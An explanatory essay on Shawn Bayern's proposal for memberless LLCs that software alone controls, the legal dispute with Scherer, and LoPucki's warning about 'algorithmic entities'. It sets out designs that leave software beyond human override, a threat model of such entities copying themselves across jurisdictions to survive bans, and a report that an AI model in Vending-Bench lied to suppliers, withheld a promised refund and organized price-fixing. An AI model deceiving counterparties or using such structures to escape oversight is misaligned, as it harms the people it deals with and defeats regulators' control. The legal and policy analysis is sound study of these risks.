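# Shawn Bayern's memberless LLC: how software could be left in sole control of a company

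## The legal background and Bayern's first argument, to 2014

A memberless limited liability company is a company without owners. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that US company law already lets such a company exist indefinitely, and that software could run it. On this view, the software gains no rights of its own but decides how the company uses the rights that every company has. No legislature would have to vote on whether machines deserve legal standing, because the arrangement relies on ordinary business law.

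### Legal persons and limited liability companies

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties under the law, which means it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It need not be conscious or have moral worth. For many purposes, the law treats organizations as if they were individuals, which Bayern calls "a convenient abstraction". Legislators could instead have created a separate procedure for each thing an organization might need to do, such as owning a building or defending a claim.

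The limited liability company, or LLC, is one such organization. Each US state has its own LLC statute, and many follow a model text, the *Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2006), or RULLCA. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), a body of lawyers appointed by the states to draft legislation that any state may adopt, wrote the model. It has no force in a state until its legislature enacts it. Nineteen states and the District of Columbia had enacted versions by about the start of 2019, according to *A Review of the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act*.

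Under RULLCA, an LLC is an entity distinct from its owners, whom the act calls members. An LLC may pursue any lawful purpose, for profit or not. Members are not liable for the company's debts merely because they are members, which is what "limited liability" means. They can run the business themselves or appoint managers, who need not be members.

An LLC's operating agreement, a private contract among the members that also binds the company, governs most of its internal affairs. A sole member can make one alone, and nobody has to file it with the state. Most of the statute consists of default rules, which apply only where the operating agreement does not provide otherwise. A smaller set of mandatory rules applies whatever the members agree. For example, the members cannot take away the company's capacity to sue and be sued in its own name.

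Dissociation is a member's departure, whether by withdrawal, death or some event that the agreement specifies. Dissolution is the event that starts the closing down of the company, which then continues only to pay its debts, distribute what remains and settle its affairs. A member's dissociation does not ordinarily cause dissolution, so the company carries on. The departure of the last member is a more difficult case, and Bayern's argument depends on how the law treats it.

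### The company that owns itself

The idea of an ownerless company is older than the software that might run one. Bayern takes it from the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who described the modern corporation in his 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* as "a machine endowed with artificial intelligence". Dan-Cohen imagined this corporation buying back its own shares until it had no outside owners but still had its property and contracts. Bayern also points to a 1999 history in which Katsuhito Iwai credits Martin Wolff and Alfred Conard with the idea as well.

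In 1986 this was a thought experiment. Bayern claimed that by 2014 it had become "surprisingly straightforward in both law and software". He based the software part of that claim on Bitcoin.

### What Bitcoin added

Programs had moved money for years. Automated trading was already a significant part of large financial institutions' business, and in the "Flash Crash" of 2010 it helped push the American stock market down briefly by almost ten percent. But the trading accounts were in the name of a person or a company, so nobody thought of the program as owning anything. A program also could not easily open its own account, because banks have to verify their customers' identities.

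Bitcoin, a digital currency whose first software appeared in 2009, works without banks. Its users' computers jointly maintain a record of all payments and agree on a single order for them, which stops anyone from spending the same coin twice. Spending a coin requires the secret cryptographic key that controls it, and a program can store a key as well as a person can. Bayern conceded that Bitcoin was not strictly necessary, since a bank that recognized its customers by passcode alone would serve the same purpose, but his point was that a legal and convenient way for software to control money now existed.

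Bayern's first example is a program that stores backup copies of customers' data and copies itself from machine to machine, much like a computer virus. Customers pay it in bitcoins, which it spends on the disk space and processing power it needs. Its code determines what it buys and how much it charges.

The second example, a network of vending machines, extends the idea to physical goods. Someone has to install the machines and fill them. The controlling software buys this labor just as it buys disk space. It offers a payment, checks that the worker has done the job and sends the money. The network might sell at lower prices because no owner expects a profit. Bayern expected some people to build such systems for the technical challenge and others because they preferred a service that aimed only to cover its costs. He compared these systems to cooperative grocery stores and mutually owned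 financial institutions, which also have no conventional profit-taking owner.

As long as suppliers and customers all deal in bitcoins, the storage program can trade without any legal status. But without that status it cannot hold legal title to a vending machine, or sue a supplier who takes the money and delivers nothing. Bayern supposed that a responsible designer would want a legal entity for the software, and he looked for one in the LLC statutes.

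### The 90-day rule

Bayern approached the question through a dispute about partnerships. The uniform partnership statute defines a partnership as an association of "two or more persons", yet it also describes how a partnership can shrink to one partner. Robert Hillman and Donald Weidner, two specialists in the field, had debated in 2012 whether the remaining partner could carry on alone. Arguably, the definition requires two persons only when the partnership is formed. Bayern asked why, if one partner can be enough, the organization needs any partners at all.

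The question matters in practice for LLCs because they can lose all their members by accident. In Bayern's example, two parents hold the family's assets through an LLC. When one parent dies, the operating agreement makes the other the sole member. When the survivor dies, the children who meet a certain criterion have thirty days to elect to become managing members. Until the first child does so, the company still owns the family's assets but has no members.

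RULLCA lets an LLC go without members for a limited time. Under section 701(a)(3), an LLC dissolves upon "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company ...". If a daughter elects to join on day 20, the count stops. If no child elects to join within the thirty days, section 401 still lets the dead parent's legal representative name a willing new member up to day 90. If no one has become a member by then, the company dissolves.

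The family's gap lasts a few weeks. To make such a gap permanent, Bayern turned to section 110(c), which lists what an operating agreement may not do. One of its eleven entries concerns dissolution, and bars the agreement from altering a court's power to dissolve the company, on a member's application, for reasons such as illegality, fraud or oppression. The list does not include the 90-day rule, so Bayern reads that rule as a default that the operating agreement can remove. On that reading, a founder can form an LLC as its sole member, provide in the agreement that the company will continue however long it lacks members, and then withdraw without the company dissolving after 90 days.

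The provision for court-ordered dissolution does little to restrain such a company, because only a member may apply for it and the company has no members left.

This is an inference from an omission, and Bayern admitted that the omission might be "an oversight". The official comments support him better than he claimed. In the comment to section 104, which Bayern's essay does not cite, NCCUSL describes the 90-day provision as "a default rule". A comment is not enacted law, but this one makes it hard to argue that the drafters meant the rule to be mandatory and forgot to list it. It does not show whether they imagined anyone using that freedom to keep a company without members forever.

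No topic took up more of the drafting than the "shelf" LLC, a company that is formed before it has any member, and the drafters finally refused to allow it. Under section 201, an LLC does not exist until it has at least one member. This rule can be read as hostility to memberless companies in general, but it also shows that the drafters knew how to require a member when they wanted one, and they required one only at formation. Under either reading, a memberless LLC has to begin with a member who later leaves.

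A challenger could also cite the last entry in section 110(c), which bars an operating agreement from restricting the rights that the act gives to outsiders. The challenger would argue that creditors benefit from dissolution because a dissolved company must pay them before it distributes anything to members. This argument looks weak because section 701(a)(3) gives creditors no right to have the company dissolved, and they keep their claims against a company that stays in business.

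An LLC with no members may still have people with a claim on its money, because under section 603 a departing member normally keeps any right to receive distributions, even after losing all say in management. A founder who wants nobody to have a claim on the profits must deal with that right in the operating agreement or join from the outset as a member with no economic stake, which section 401 permits.

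### Why one state is enough

Bayern needed only some states' statutes to allow an LLC without members. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is formed governs its internal affairs, wherever it does business. A founder in a state that requires members can therefore form the LLC in a state that does not. Section 801 of RULLCA includes this doctrine and adds that a state may not refuse to register an out-of-state LLC merely because the two states' laws differ. Once formed, the LLC can own property, open a bank account, make contracts and hire a lawyer.

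Bayern had to infer from what RULLCA's list left out that the 90-day rule could be changed by agreement, but at least one state, Maryland, allows this expressly. He did not mention Maryland. The 90-day rule its legislature adopted in 1997 applied "except as otherwise provided in the operating agreement", as the Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 1997* (1997) record. The version that FindLaw gives as current in January 2025 still begins "Unless otherwise agreed".

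The internal affairs doctrine covers only relations among the company, its members and its managers. Other law governs dealings with outsiders. According to the comments to the 2013 revision of the model act, the *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2006), whether someone had the power to commit the company to a contract is not an internal affair. This question matters for a company run by software, and the law of the place where the dealing happened may decide it.

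Bayern's main point still holds under the 2013 revision, because the only causes of dissolution that an operating agreement cannot waive are those in section 701(a)(4). But the revision added a practical obstacle by requiring a company's annual report to name at least one member or, if managers run the company, at least one manager. The operating agreement cannot waive this requirement either. A company with no members would therefore have to name a manager, and software alone does not qualify because a manager is by definition a person in the legal sense, such as a human being or another company.

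In his essay, Bayern explained with some care how an LLC could lose its last member, but he barely explained how the software would come to direct it. The operating agreement is the natural place for an instruction to follow a program's output, because RULLCA gives it authority over "the activities of the company and the conduct of those activities". Bayern's later four-step method supplies the missing explanation.

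### Who answers for the harm

An LLC's liability shield protects members from the company's debts and from liability they would bear only because they are members, but it does not cover their own wrongs. NCCUSL gives the example of a manager who defames someone while acting for the company. The victim can sue the manager directly. Bayern argued that, in the same way, a person who negligently sets a dangerous system in motion probably remains liable whether or not an LLC is involved.

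He argued that if the LLC gives designers no extra protection, selfish ones have little reason to form one, and their software will operate with no registered address and no entity for victims to sue. He therefore suggested that future statutes might treat harm done by an electronic agent as the company's wrong, for which the designer would not be directly liable. That would encourage designers to register, but it would also weaken the safeguard he had just described. For software that nobody registers, he thought courts could act against the system itself, for instance by seizing the cryptographic keys that control its money.

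Bayern also suggested that a state might permit the memberless LLC if the company paid an annual fee, provided a digital address for the delivery of lawsuits, and paid any judgments against it as a condition of staying in business. He considered this "extremely close" to existing practice. He was right about fees, since RULLCA lets a state dissolve an LLC that does not pay them, but the other two terms depart further from existing law than he acknowledged. RULLCA requires every LLC to keep an agent in the state to receive lawsuits, and the agent must be a resident individual or an organization with authority to do business there, so an email address would not be enough. Section 705 does not include an unpaid judgment among the grounds on which a state official may dissolve a company.

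Bayern doubted that the artificial intelligence of 2014 could work out how to respond to a lawsuit, so he proposed that the software hire a lawyer when it received a court document with a valid digital signature. He answered the worry about "a soulless entity" answerable to no one mainly by saying that such businesses might be useful. Lynn LoPucki took up that worry at length in 2018. Bayern called the legal analysis "exploratory" and thought it too early for definite opinions on what the law ought to do.

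## The four-step method and the dispute over its legality, 2015 to 2019

The 2014 essay left largely open how software would come to direct the company. Bayern explained this in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, which the *Stanford Technology Law Review* published in 2015 and the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* reprinted in 2016. The paper set out a procedure that a lawyer could follow, which also gave critics something specific to criticize. By 2019, Bayern and his main opponent, the lawyer Matthew Scherer, were arguing over single clauses of state statutes.

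### The four steps

One person, whom Bayern calls the founder, carries out the whole procedure.

1. The founder files the paperwork for a member-managed LLC, meaning one that its owners run without appointed managers, and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company takes whatever actions an autonomous system determines. "Autonomous system" is Bayern's term for software, or any other process, that acts without continuing human direction.
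3. The founder transfers to the company the equipment that the system runs on and any intellectual property that covers it.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

After step 4 the company still owns its property and makes contracts, and the operating agreement makes the software's decisions the company's decisions, which nobody inside the company can overrule. External law applies as before, so a regulator can prohibit what the company does and anyone it injures can sue it. Bayern claims only that the software can use these private-law powers in practice, and his argument does not cover constitutional rights.

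The software could be as simple as a program that brokers online storage, but a company that ignored a lawsuit would lose it by default. Bayern later suggested that the founder could hire a lawyer at the outset, with power only to defend the company in court.

In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), Bayern and five co-authors based in Europe, including Burri, described a founder who might want to leave software in control of a company. This founder wants to preserve a digital archive forever but does not trust a succession of directors to do it. The founder would therefore give the archive's software some money and a legal entity, and then let it run.

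A corporation would suit this founder less well. According to the notes to *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law*, the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state corporation statutes, requires directors to be human and some shares to carry full voting rights. LLC statutes leave much more to the operating agreement.

### Agreements that defer to software

Steps 1 and 3 are uncontroversial. Step 2 depends on what Bayern and his co-authors call the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle". An enforceable agreement can attach legal consequences to any fact that a court can establish, including a program's output on a given day. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), Bayern gives the example of business owners whose pay depends on a formula that software calculates and that no human follows in detail. Their operating agreement makes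 the result binding. If an agreement can let a program make one decision in this way, it can let a program make all of them.

Bayern takes the condition that the output be "verifiable" from economists who study contracts. An output is verifiable, roughly, if a court can confirm what it was. The principle does not require a computer, so a procedure that people carry out by hand would also qualify.

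Step 2 requires only that an agreement can adopt a program's output, and commercial practice shows that it can. "Equivalence" overstates this, because ordinary agreements are full of terms such as "reasonable" that no program computes and that judges have to interpret.

A possible objection is that an agreement to do whatever software decides is too indefinite to enforce. Bayern based this objection on the work of his Florida State colleague Lauren Henry Scholz, who had not applied it to LLCs. In *Algorithmic Contracts*, Scholz (2017) saw only a "tenuous case" under existing doctrine for enforcing contracts made by "black box" algorithms, whose reasoning people cannot follow in advance. Bayern replied that courts enforce far vaguer agreements, and that the founder can make this one as definite as necessary.

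Scholz's own distinctions partly support him. She saw less difficulty when parties agree to let an algorithm later fill a gap in their contract, which she compared to a promise to pay the market price on a certain date. She expected existing doctrine to restrain excessively broad gaps, and an agreement that leaves every business decision to software has about as broad a gap as possible. But the founder makes this agreement alone, so no second party's consent is in doubt.

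Her objection is stronger later, when the software bargains with customers and suppliers. Scholz proposed that courts treat the algorithm as the company's agent, on the theory that the company authorized or ratified the algorithm's actions. In a memberless company, the only human authorization is what the founder wrote before leaving, and a court would have to decide what that authorization covers.

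### When the company has not signed

Two New York rulings raise a different problem for step 2. In *Matter of Wythe Berry LLC v Goldman* (2024), the Appellate Division's First Department, an intermediate appeals court, considered a dispute involving a company behind a Brooklyn hotel. The company's members had amended the operating agreement to send disputes to arbitration, but nobody had signed the amendment for the company. The court held that the arbitration clause did not bind the company. New York's statute defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, and the company is a separate legal entity.

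In 2025 the same court applied the rule to a manager-managed company in *Gurney-Goldman v Sol Goldman Invs. LLC*, even though people had followed the agreement in running the company and opening its bank accounts. The law firm DarrowEverett, in *LLC's Failure to Execute Operating Agreement Opens Legal Trapdoor*, cites similar holdings by Virginia's Supreme Court in 2008 and an Illinois appeals court in 2010.

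RULLCA binds a company to its operating agreement whether or not the company has assented. Delaware, which has not adopted RULLCA, has the same rule, as the lawyers Smith, Miller and Pfingsten note in *Drawing the Line*.

Neither New York case involved software, so applying them to Bayern's method is an inference. If a New York company has not signed its operating agreement, the clause that adopts the software's decisions may have bound only the founder, who has left. The founder can easily prevent this by signing for the company before leaving. Smith, Gambrell & Russell recommend checking for the company's signature as a routine precaution in *NY LLCs Not Automatically Bound to Operating Agreement* (2025). The 2017 version of the method already allowed for the company to be a party, since the founder enters into the agreement "along, possibly, with the LLC".

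### What the definitions require

Most of the dispute concerned step 4. Scherer argued in a series of blog posts in 2017, and then in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. Bayern quoted and answered Scherer's main points in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019).

Scherer relied heavily on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", and he concluded that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". Bayern replied that a definition cannot override the operative rules of the same statute. The New York definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and section 701 deals expressly with companies that have lost their last member. He also cited a drafting rule that NCCUSL has followed since 1953: "Do not include substantive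 provisions in a definition."

Bayern is right that a company does not, by definition, end when it loses its last member. If it did, section 701 could not allow the company to continue afterwards. But the section is narrower than he suggested. He wrote in his 2019 summary that it allows a company to exist without members for 180 days, or for another period set by the operating agreement. According to the text in the New York State Senate's *Section 701 Dissolution* (2014), a company dissolves "at any time there are no members" unless, within that period, the last member's legal representative agrees in writing to continue it and to the admission of a new member. The admission then takes effect from the moment the last member left, so the company is legally treated as never having been without a member.

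The 180 days are therefore a deadline for finding a successor. A founder could write in a deadline of five hundred years, but a judge might well question whether anyone intended to meet it. The rescue provision also applies "unless otherwise provided in the operating agreement". A defender of the method could read those words as permission to replace the whole arrangement, but they may only let an agreement rule out the rescue. New York looks like a poor choice for step 4.

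Scherer argued that the statutes in the RULLCA states recognize only member-managed and manager-managed companies, and that a company without members or managers is neither. But RULLCA defines a member-managed company as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so a company with no members or managers counts as member-managed. That does not show that such a company could meet its other obligations. The 2013 revision requires an annual report that names a member or a manager, an obstacle that Bayern's essay does not address.

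Scherer also argued from the pronouns in New York's statute, which refers to a manager as "him or her". He called this a "legislative Freudian slip" that revealed an intention to keep human beings in ultimate control. The pronouns are weak evidence of that because, as Bayern answered, companies have managed other companies for decades and statutes often use "his or her" for parties that may be businesses. A later law review article, *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, also treats it as settled that a legal person can manage a noncorporate firm.

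### Companies that begin without members

Bayern thought Scherer's most serious mistake was assuming that the drafters of LLC statutes had never considered a company without members. His best example is Virginia, where *§ 13.1-1038.1. Admission of members* of the state code provides for an LLC "that has no members as of the commencement of its existence". According to Bayern, Virginia also sets no default time limit for replacing a last member who leaves. North Carolina used to require "one or more initial members" but dropped the requirement.

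He also counted RULLCA, because one clause covers a company that "will have no members" when the state files its certificate. That reading overstates the model act, since the clause concerns only the filing of paperwork and section 201 still requires a first member.

The Virginia provision shows that an LLC without members is not a contradiction in terms, but it does not show that any legislature approved of a company that would never have members again. These rules serve people who want to form a company now and bring in the owners later, and Bayern accepted that such a company differs from one that software runs. He and his co-authors had conceded in 2017 that state statutes "often do not permit or envision" the entity he had in mind. That concession does little to weaken his argument, because he needs only one state that permits the entity.

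Bayern's argument about the 90-day rule is stronger. Scherer argued that an operating agreement could not change the rule because the act does not expressly authorize this. But the rule is not on the list of mandatory rules, and Bayern could now also cite the official comment on section 701 in the 2013 revision, which classes it as a default rule. This is probably the strongest evidence he could have without a court judgment.

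The two also disagreed about what dissolution does. Scherer quoted a 1934 New York decision that equated dissolution with a corporation's "utter extinction". The state's highest court reversed that decision the following year. Under modern statutes, a dissolved company can still sue and defend itself while it winds up its affairs, which may take years. Bayern suggested that an algorithm could direct even this stage. That may be possible, but a company that is closing down would not satisfy a founder who wanted a perpetual archive.

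### The robot's house

Scherer argued more broadly that courts would reject the whole result as absurd, whatever the statutes seem to permit. He cited a dictionary definition of law as something that orders "human activities and relations". Bayern replied that he would gladly abandon a literal reading that led to bad results, but that a court would need a substantive reason to do so. He doubted that a court would find one in an actual case.

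His example is a robot that directs a memberless LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover that a robot controls the company and go to court, perhaps together with the seller. If the judge declared the company dissolved, the seller could hardly get the house back and also keep the $350,000, and the state would have no obvious reason to seize the house and auction it. Undoing the transactions of an online storage service would be even harder, because it might have completed millions of them by the time anyone objected.

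Bayern also asked what claim the neighbors would bring. New York's statute supports his doubt. *§ 702. Judicial dissolution* (2026), as published by Counsel Stack, allows a court to dissolve an LLC only "on application by or for a member".

But the neighbors are convenient opponents for him because they have no money at stake, while the founder's heirs might have a lot. Unless the founder had given up the right to distributions, dissolution could bring the heirs the value of the house, including the $40,000 gain. Once a New York company has dissolved, the New York State Senate's *Section 703 Winding up* lets a member's legal representative or assignee ask a court to take over the winding up. The argument over step 4 could well first reach a judge because a founder had carelessly kept the right to distributions.

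Bayern had a good answer to the charge of novelty, which was that one-person companies were once controversial too. He quoted a 1953 article that doubted whether company law was ever meant to include them, even though courts had generally come to accept them. He was less convincing when he argued that an idea cannot be absurd if scholars have debated it for decades. Those scholars were mostly debating whether the law should recognize intelligent machines as persons. A court could take that debate seriously and still doubt that legislatures had settled it by accident in their LLC statutes.

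No court appears to have ruled on a memberless LLC controlled by software. The New York decisions on unsigned agreements concern companies with human owners. Bayern expected no answers about who could sue, and on what grounds, "until we see the structures in practice". Scherer's textual arguments are weak in the RULLCA states and stronger in New York than Bayern acknowledged. The absurdity argument is an untested prediction about how judges would react.

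### Companies that own each other

Bayern offered two fallbacks in case step 4 failed. Both leave the company with members who have no practical control.

In the first arrangement, the founder forms two companies, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that defers to software. The founder then makes A a member of B and B a member of A, and withdraws from both. Each company now has one member, so neither the 90-day rule nor New York's section 701 applies. The arrangement also seems to deal with the annual report, because each company can name the other on it.

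Corporation statutes restrict voting in similar arrangements. In Delaware, if one corporation holds a majority of another's voting shares, the second cannot vote any shares it holds in the first. LLC statutes generally contain no such restriction, and Bayern noted that his scheme does not require either company to vote. But by default a sole member can amend the operating agreement, so the software that directs A could rewrite the rules that govern B unless the founder had forbidden it.

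Cross-ownership avoids every objection that depends on a company having no members. It does not answer the charge of absurdity, because a judge who thinks every company must have a human being behind it will not find one behind A or B.

### Votes that nobody can win

The second fallback keeps human members but makes it practically impossible for them to act. Bayern imagines 1,000 people, scattered and mostly strangers, who each accept a small payment to join an LLC. The company follows its software unless 990 of them agree to a new business decision or a change in the operating agreement. Twenty have promised, for another small payment, to vote no on everything, so at most 980 can vote yes, ten fewer than required.

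Four sympathetic members would probably be enough if the agreement required them to act unanimously and they contracted not to interfere. Even one might be enough, because RULLCA lets an operating agreement require an outsider's approval, or some other condition, before it can be amended. A founder could therefore remain the sole member and still be unable to change the rules.

This version is hard to challenge legally, because supermajority rules are common and voting agreements are lawful even in corporations. It also strengthens Bayern's reply to the charge of absurdity. A court that struck down the memberless LLC would have to explain why it allowed an LLC with a thousand members who can do nothing, or find a principled limit on how hard an agreement may make it to outvote the software.

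The weakness of the thousand-member design is that any member could ask a court to dissolve the company, a risk that a memberless company does not face. Judges rarely grant such requests. In a 2010 case about deadlock, a New York appeals court held that the test was whether the company could still pursue its purpose under its operating agreement. A company whose agreement tells it to follow software can do that however divided its members are. Bayern proposed further private contracts to discourage such suits, but it is uncertain whether a judge would enforce a promise never to use a right that the operating agreement could not take away.

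Bayern added that operating agreements are private documents, so outsiders may never learn how a particular company makes its decisions.

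## LoPucki's warning about companies controlled by algorithms, and the replies to it

In *Algorithmic Entities*, Lynn LoPucki (2018), then a law professor at UCLA, treated the privacy of operating agreements as part of a threat to human survival, whereas for Bayern it was a detail. LoPucki used the term "algorithmic entity" for a company in which software makes the decisions without human participation and no human can still modify that software. He thought Bayern's reading of the statutes on memberless LLCs "questionable", but he accepted the conclusion because two LLCs that own each other avoid the problem. Most of Scherer's textual objections therefore do not affect LoPucki's argument.

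### What a company adds to software

LoPucki's example is a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom in bitcoin. The program can commit the crime and collect the money without legal status, but it cannot lease a building with the proceeds, open a bank account or sue a supplier. It could invent a human identity, but that takes fraud, which could be discovered whenever someone wants to meet the person. A company is lawful and familiar to other businesses, and nobody is surprised when it sends a different employee to each meeting.

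Bayern had argued in 2015 that putting software in sole control of a company adds little danger, since software can already do most of these things with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki disagreed, because almost any human collaborator would refuse to go past some point, while software without sympathy might not. The state can threaten a human controller with prison, and friends and colleagues can also put pressure on that person. Software is also easy to copy, and a new company to house the copy could cost as little as seventy dollars.

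Copying also spreads the risk of a ban. LoPucki imagined ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 percent chance of banning such companies, and said that software with a company in each could expect to survive in one. One is the average number of jurisdictions where it would survive. If the ten decisions are independent, there is about a 35 percent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that all ten ban such companies, and so about a 65 percent chance that the software survives in at least one.

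LoPucki concluded that these companies would prosper "first and most" in crime and terrorism, where being impossible to jail helps most. This comparative advantage does not show that most founders would want a criminal company, and LoPucki himself listed philanthropy and curiosity among their likely motives. He also listed escaping liability, because prosecutors might be unable to prove that a founder intended a crime that the software later chose. California has since closed part of the equivalent gap in civil liability. A law in force since January 2026 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm on its own, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*.

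### Whether software can run a business

LoPucki's evidence that software could run a business is now dated. He cited programs that had beaten the best human players at chess, Go and *Jeopardy!*, and reported that most commentators thought equally sophisticated software could run a profitable business. Even then, winning a game with fixed rules was weak evidence that a program could deal with suppliers. He put the cost of a computer able to run a modified copy of IBM's *Jeopardy!* program at $500,000 to $1 million.

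Later trials tested the ability directly. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes below cost. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools mostly avoided losses, though employees could still talk them into bad deals.

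Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business. In the second version, the model starts with $500 and trades for a simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, finished with about $8,000 on average. It was told to do whatever it took to maximize its balance, and Andon Labs reported that it lied to suppliers, promised a refund that it never paid and, in a version with competitors, organized price-fixing. This mildly supports LoPucki's point about ruthlessness, though no real person lost anything. Neither trial tested the legal arrangement, because people owned the shop and could stop the experiment.

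### Which companies software can control

LoPucki gave four reasons why law could not contain algorithmic entities. The first was the range of companies open to them. Bayern had thought corporations unsuitable because their directors must be human, but LoPucki answered that a Delaware corporation need not have directors. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation, with a certificate providing that an LLC would manage it and that it would have no board. Delaware accepted the certificate, and later an annual report that named no director. The Model Business Corporation Act also lets shareholders agree to eliminate the board.

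He then surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the United States and reported on the type of company in each that was most open to control by software. The table gives his findings as of 2018.

| Company type | Can two own each other? | Humans the law requires | Can it move its registration abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | Yes | None | Yes |
| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | Doubtful | None | By selling its assets |
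| UK company | No | One director | Yes, to some countries |
| Chinese LLC | Yes | One director, one supervisor | No |
| German GmbH | Yes | One director | Yes, to some countries |
| Japanese LLC | Yes | One representative | No |
| Indian limited liability partnership | Yes | Two designated partners | In two steps |
| Swiss LLC | No | One managing director | Yes |

None of the eight jurisdictions in LoPucki's survey allows a company without members. He claims in his abstract that software can lawfully have "exclusive control" of most entity forms in most countries, but his survey does not support this. Six of the eight require at least one human, even though he picked the most favorable form in each.

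LoPucki answered that the required humans have little power. Indian law gives the designated partners only compliance duties, and in Britain two corporate directors could outvote the human one. There is also a large trade in nominee directors, who do as their clients tell them, and records listed two people as directors of more than 4,000 companies each. He made exceptions for China and for Switzerland, where managing directors cannot give up their duty of overall management. This is a good argument that software could control many foreign companies in practice. But those companies would still have a human whom a prosecutor could charge, which weakens his claim that nobody can be deterred.

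Bayern and colleagues describe how German legal writers have debated the *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, or "no-man company", for more than a century. A GmbH, the German equivalent of an LLC, can lose its only member by acquiring its own shares, for example when the owner dies and leaves them to the company. In 1915 Max Hachenburg argued that a GmbH without members could last indefinitely. Some later writers held that any act creating one is void. The prevailing view is that it can exist, but only in transition to dissolution.

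One objection to the permanent version is that it would evade the law of foundations, the usual German form for an organization without owners. Another is that nobody would be left to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues reply that this second objection is much weaker once software can make decisions. They have a point in theory, but German law still requires a human director.

Bayern and colleagues say that the sole member of a German GmbH must be a human being, while LoPucki found that it can be another company. LoPucki is right, since German companies routinely own all the shares of GmbH subsidiaries. The rule matters here because cross-ownership depends on a company being allowed to be the sole member.

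Swiss law is stricter. The 2017 study concluded that only humans can sit on the supreme governing body of a Swiss private-law entity, so a Swiss company cannot do without them. Daniel Häusermann, who co-wrote that study and had examined Swiss law separately in 2016, also expected more demand for software-run entities that serve human ends, such as profit or charity, than for entities with no human beneficiaries. If he is right, many of these companies will pay money to someone investigators can look for.

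### Moving and hiding

LoPucki's next reason was that a company can change the law that governs it without moving its operations. It can sell its assets to a new company elsewhere, merge into a foreign company or, in many places, convert into one. Delaware and Nevada also let a non-US company register there while it still exists at home, so it has another legal home if its first government turns hostile. Of the eight jurisdictions, only China and Japan offered no route in or out.

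However, a company's warehouses stay where they are when it changes its registration. LoPucki conceded that a government can seize property that remains in its territory and can make compliance a condition of doing business there, but he argued that governments generally choose not to regulate foreign companies in this way. They could reverse that choice, and a network of vending machines would be much easier to reach than an online storage service. LoPucki also assumed, for the purposes of the article, that governments would fail to regulate the software directly, and much of his pessimism depends on that assumption.

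LoPucki made a stronger case that governments do not know who controls the companies they register. Delaware asked for the names of the person filing the papers, an agent to receive lawsuits and a contact for that agent, and all three could be hired intermediaries. LoPucki cited experiments by J.C. Sharman and others, who sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms in 181 countries. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. In an earlier test, Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation that did not show his name and opened an account for it at a large American bank using a scan of a driver's license with an old address.

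The obvious remedy is to make companies report their beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control them. A company run by software would then have to disclose that software controlled it or name a false owner, and investigators say that people who pose as owners usually confess. LoPucki thought the United States was unlikely to adopt this rule, citing an estimate that gave an earlier bill a 1 percent chance of passing.

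Congress passed it as the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. The act at first required a wide range of businesses to report their owners, officers and other controllers to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), according to Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. In March 2025 an interim rule exempted companies formed in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that a final rule made the exemption permanent from August 14, 2026, and that only some companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state must still report. FinCEN will also delete what US persons have already reported, according to the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

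LoPucki was therefore wrong about Congress but, for now, right about the outcome. The founder of an American memberless LLC has no duty under the act to tell FinCEN that software controls the company. This could change again, because the exemption is an agency rule and the statute remains in place. The law firm Butler Snow says in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* that the exemption is "not necessarily" the end of the act for domestic companies.

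### Competition for registrations

LoPucki's last reason was that governments compete to register companies, which he expected to make the other reasons persist. Governments earn money from registration, and in the mid-2000s it supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. A government that adds restrictions loses customers to one that does not. Bayern had written that legislatures could "easily" amend their LLC acts if they disliked software-run companies. LoPucki replied that a legislature had little reason to do so, since most founders would buy the company they wanted somewhere else.

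Recent events partly support him. A draft Delaware bill would let AI agents manage companies, and Argentina's government has proposed a "non-human corporation". But Argentina's bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*.

Competition between states also matters less where national law applies wherever a company is registered. For example, anyone who controls more than 5 percent of the shares of a company listed in the United States must disclose it. LoPucki accepted that a software-run company could secretly control a listed company only by committing securities fraud. The US Treasury, not a state offering better terms, retreated on the duty to report beneficial owners, although LoPucki would add that sellers of anonymous companies had resisted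 that duty for years.

To prevent algorithmic entities or control them, he thought, the law would have to change in four ways:

- It would have to regulate advanced AI directly, by requiring certain features in the programs and checking that developers had installed them.
- It would have to forbid software to control companies.
- It would have to make every company reveal its beneficial owners.
- It would have to let governments trace international payments automatically and in real time, which would mean changing treaties.

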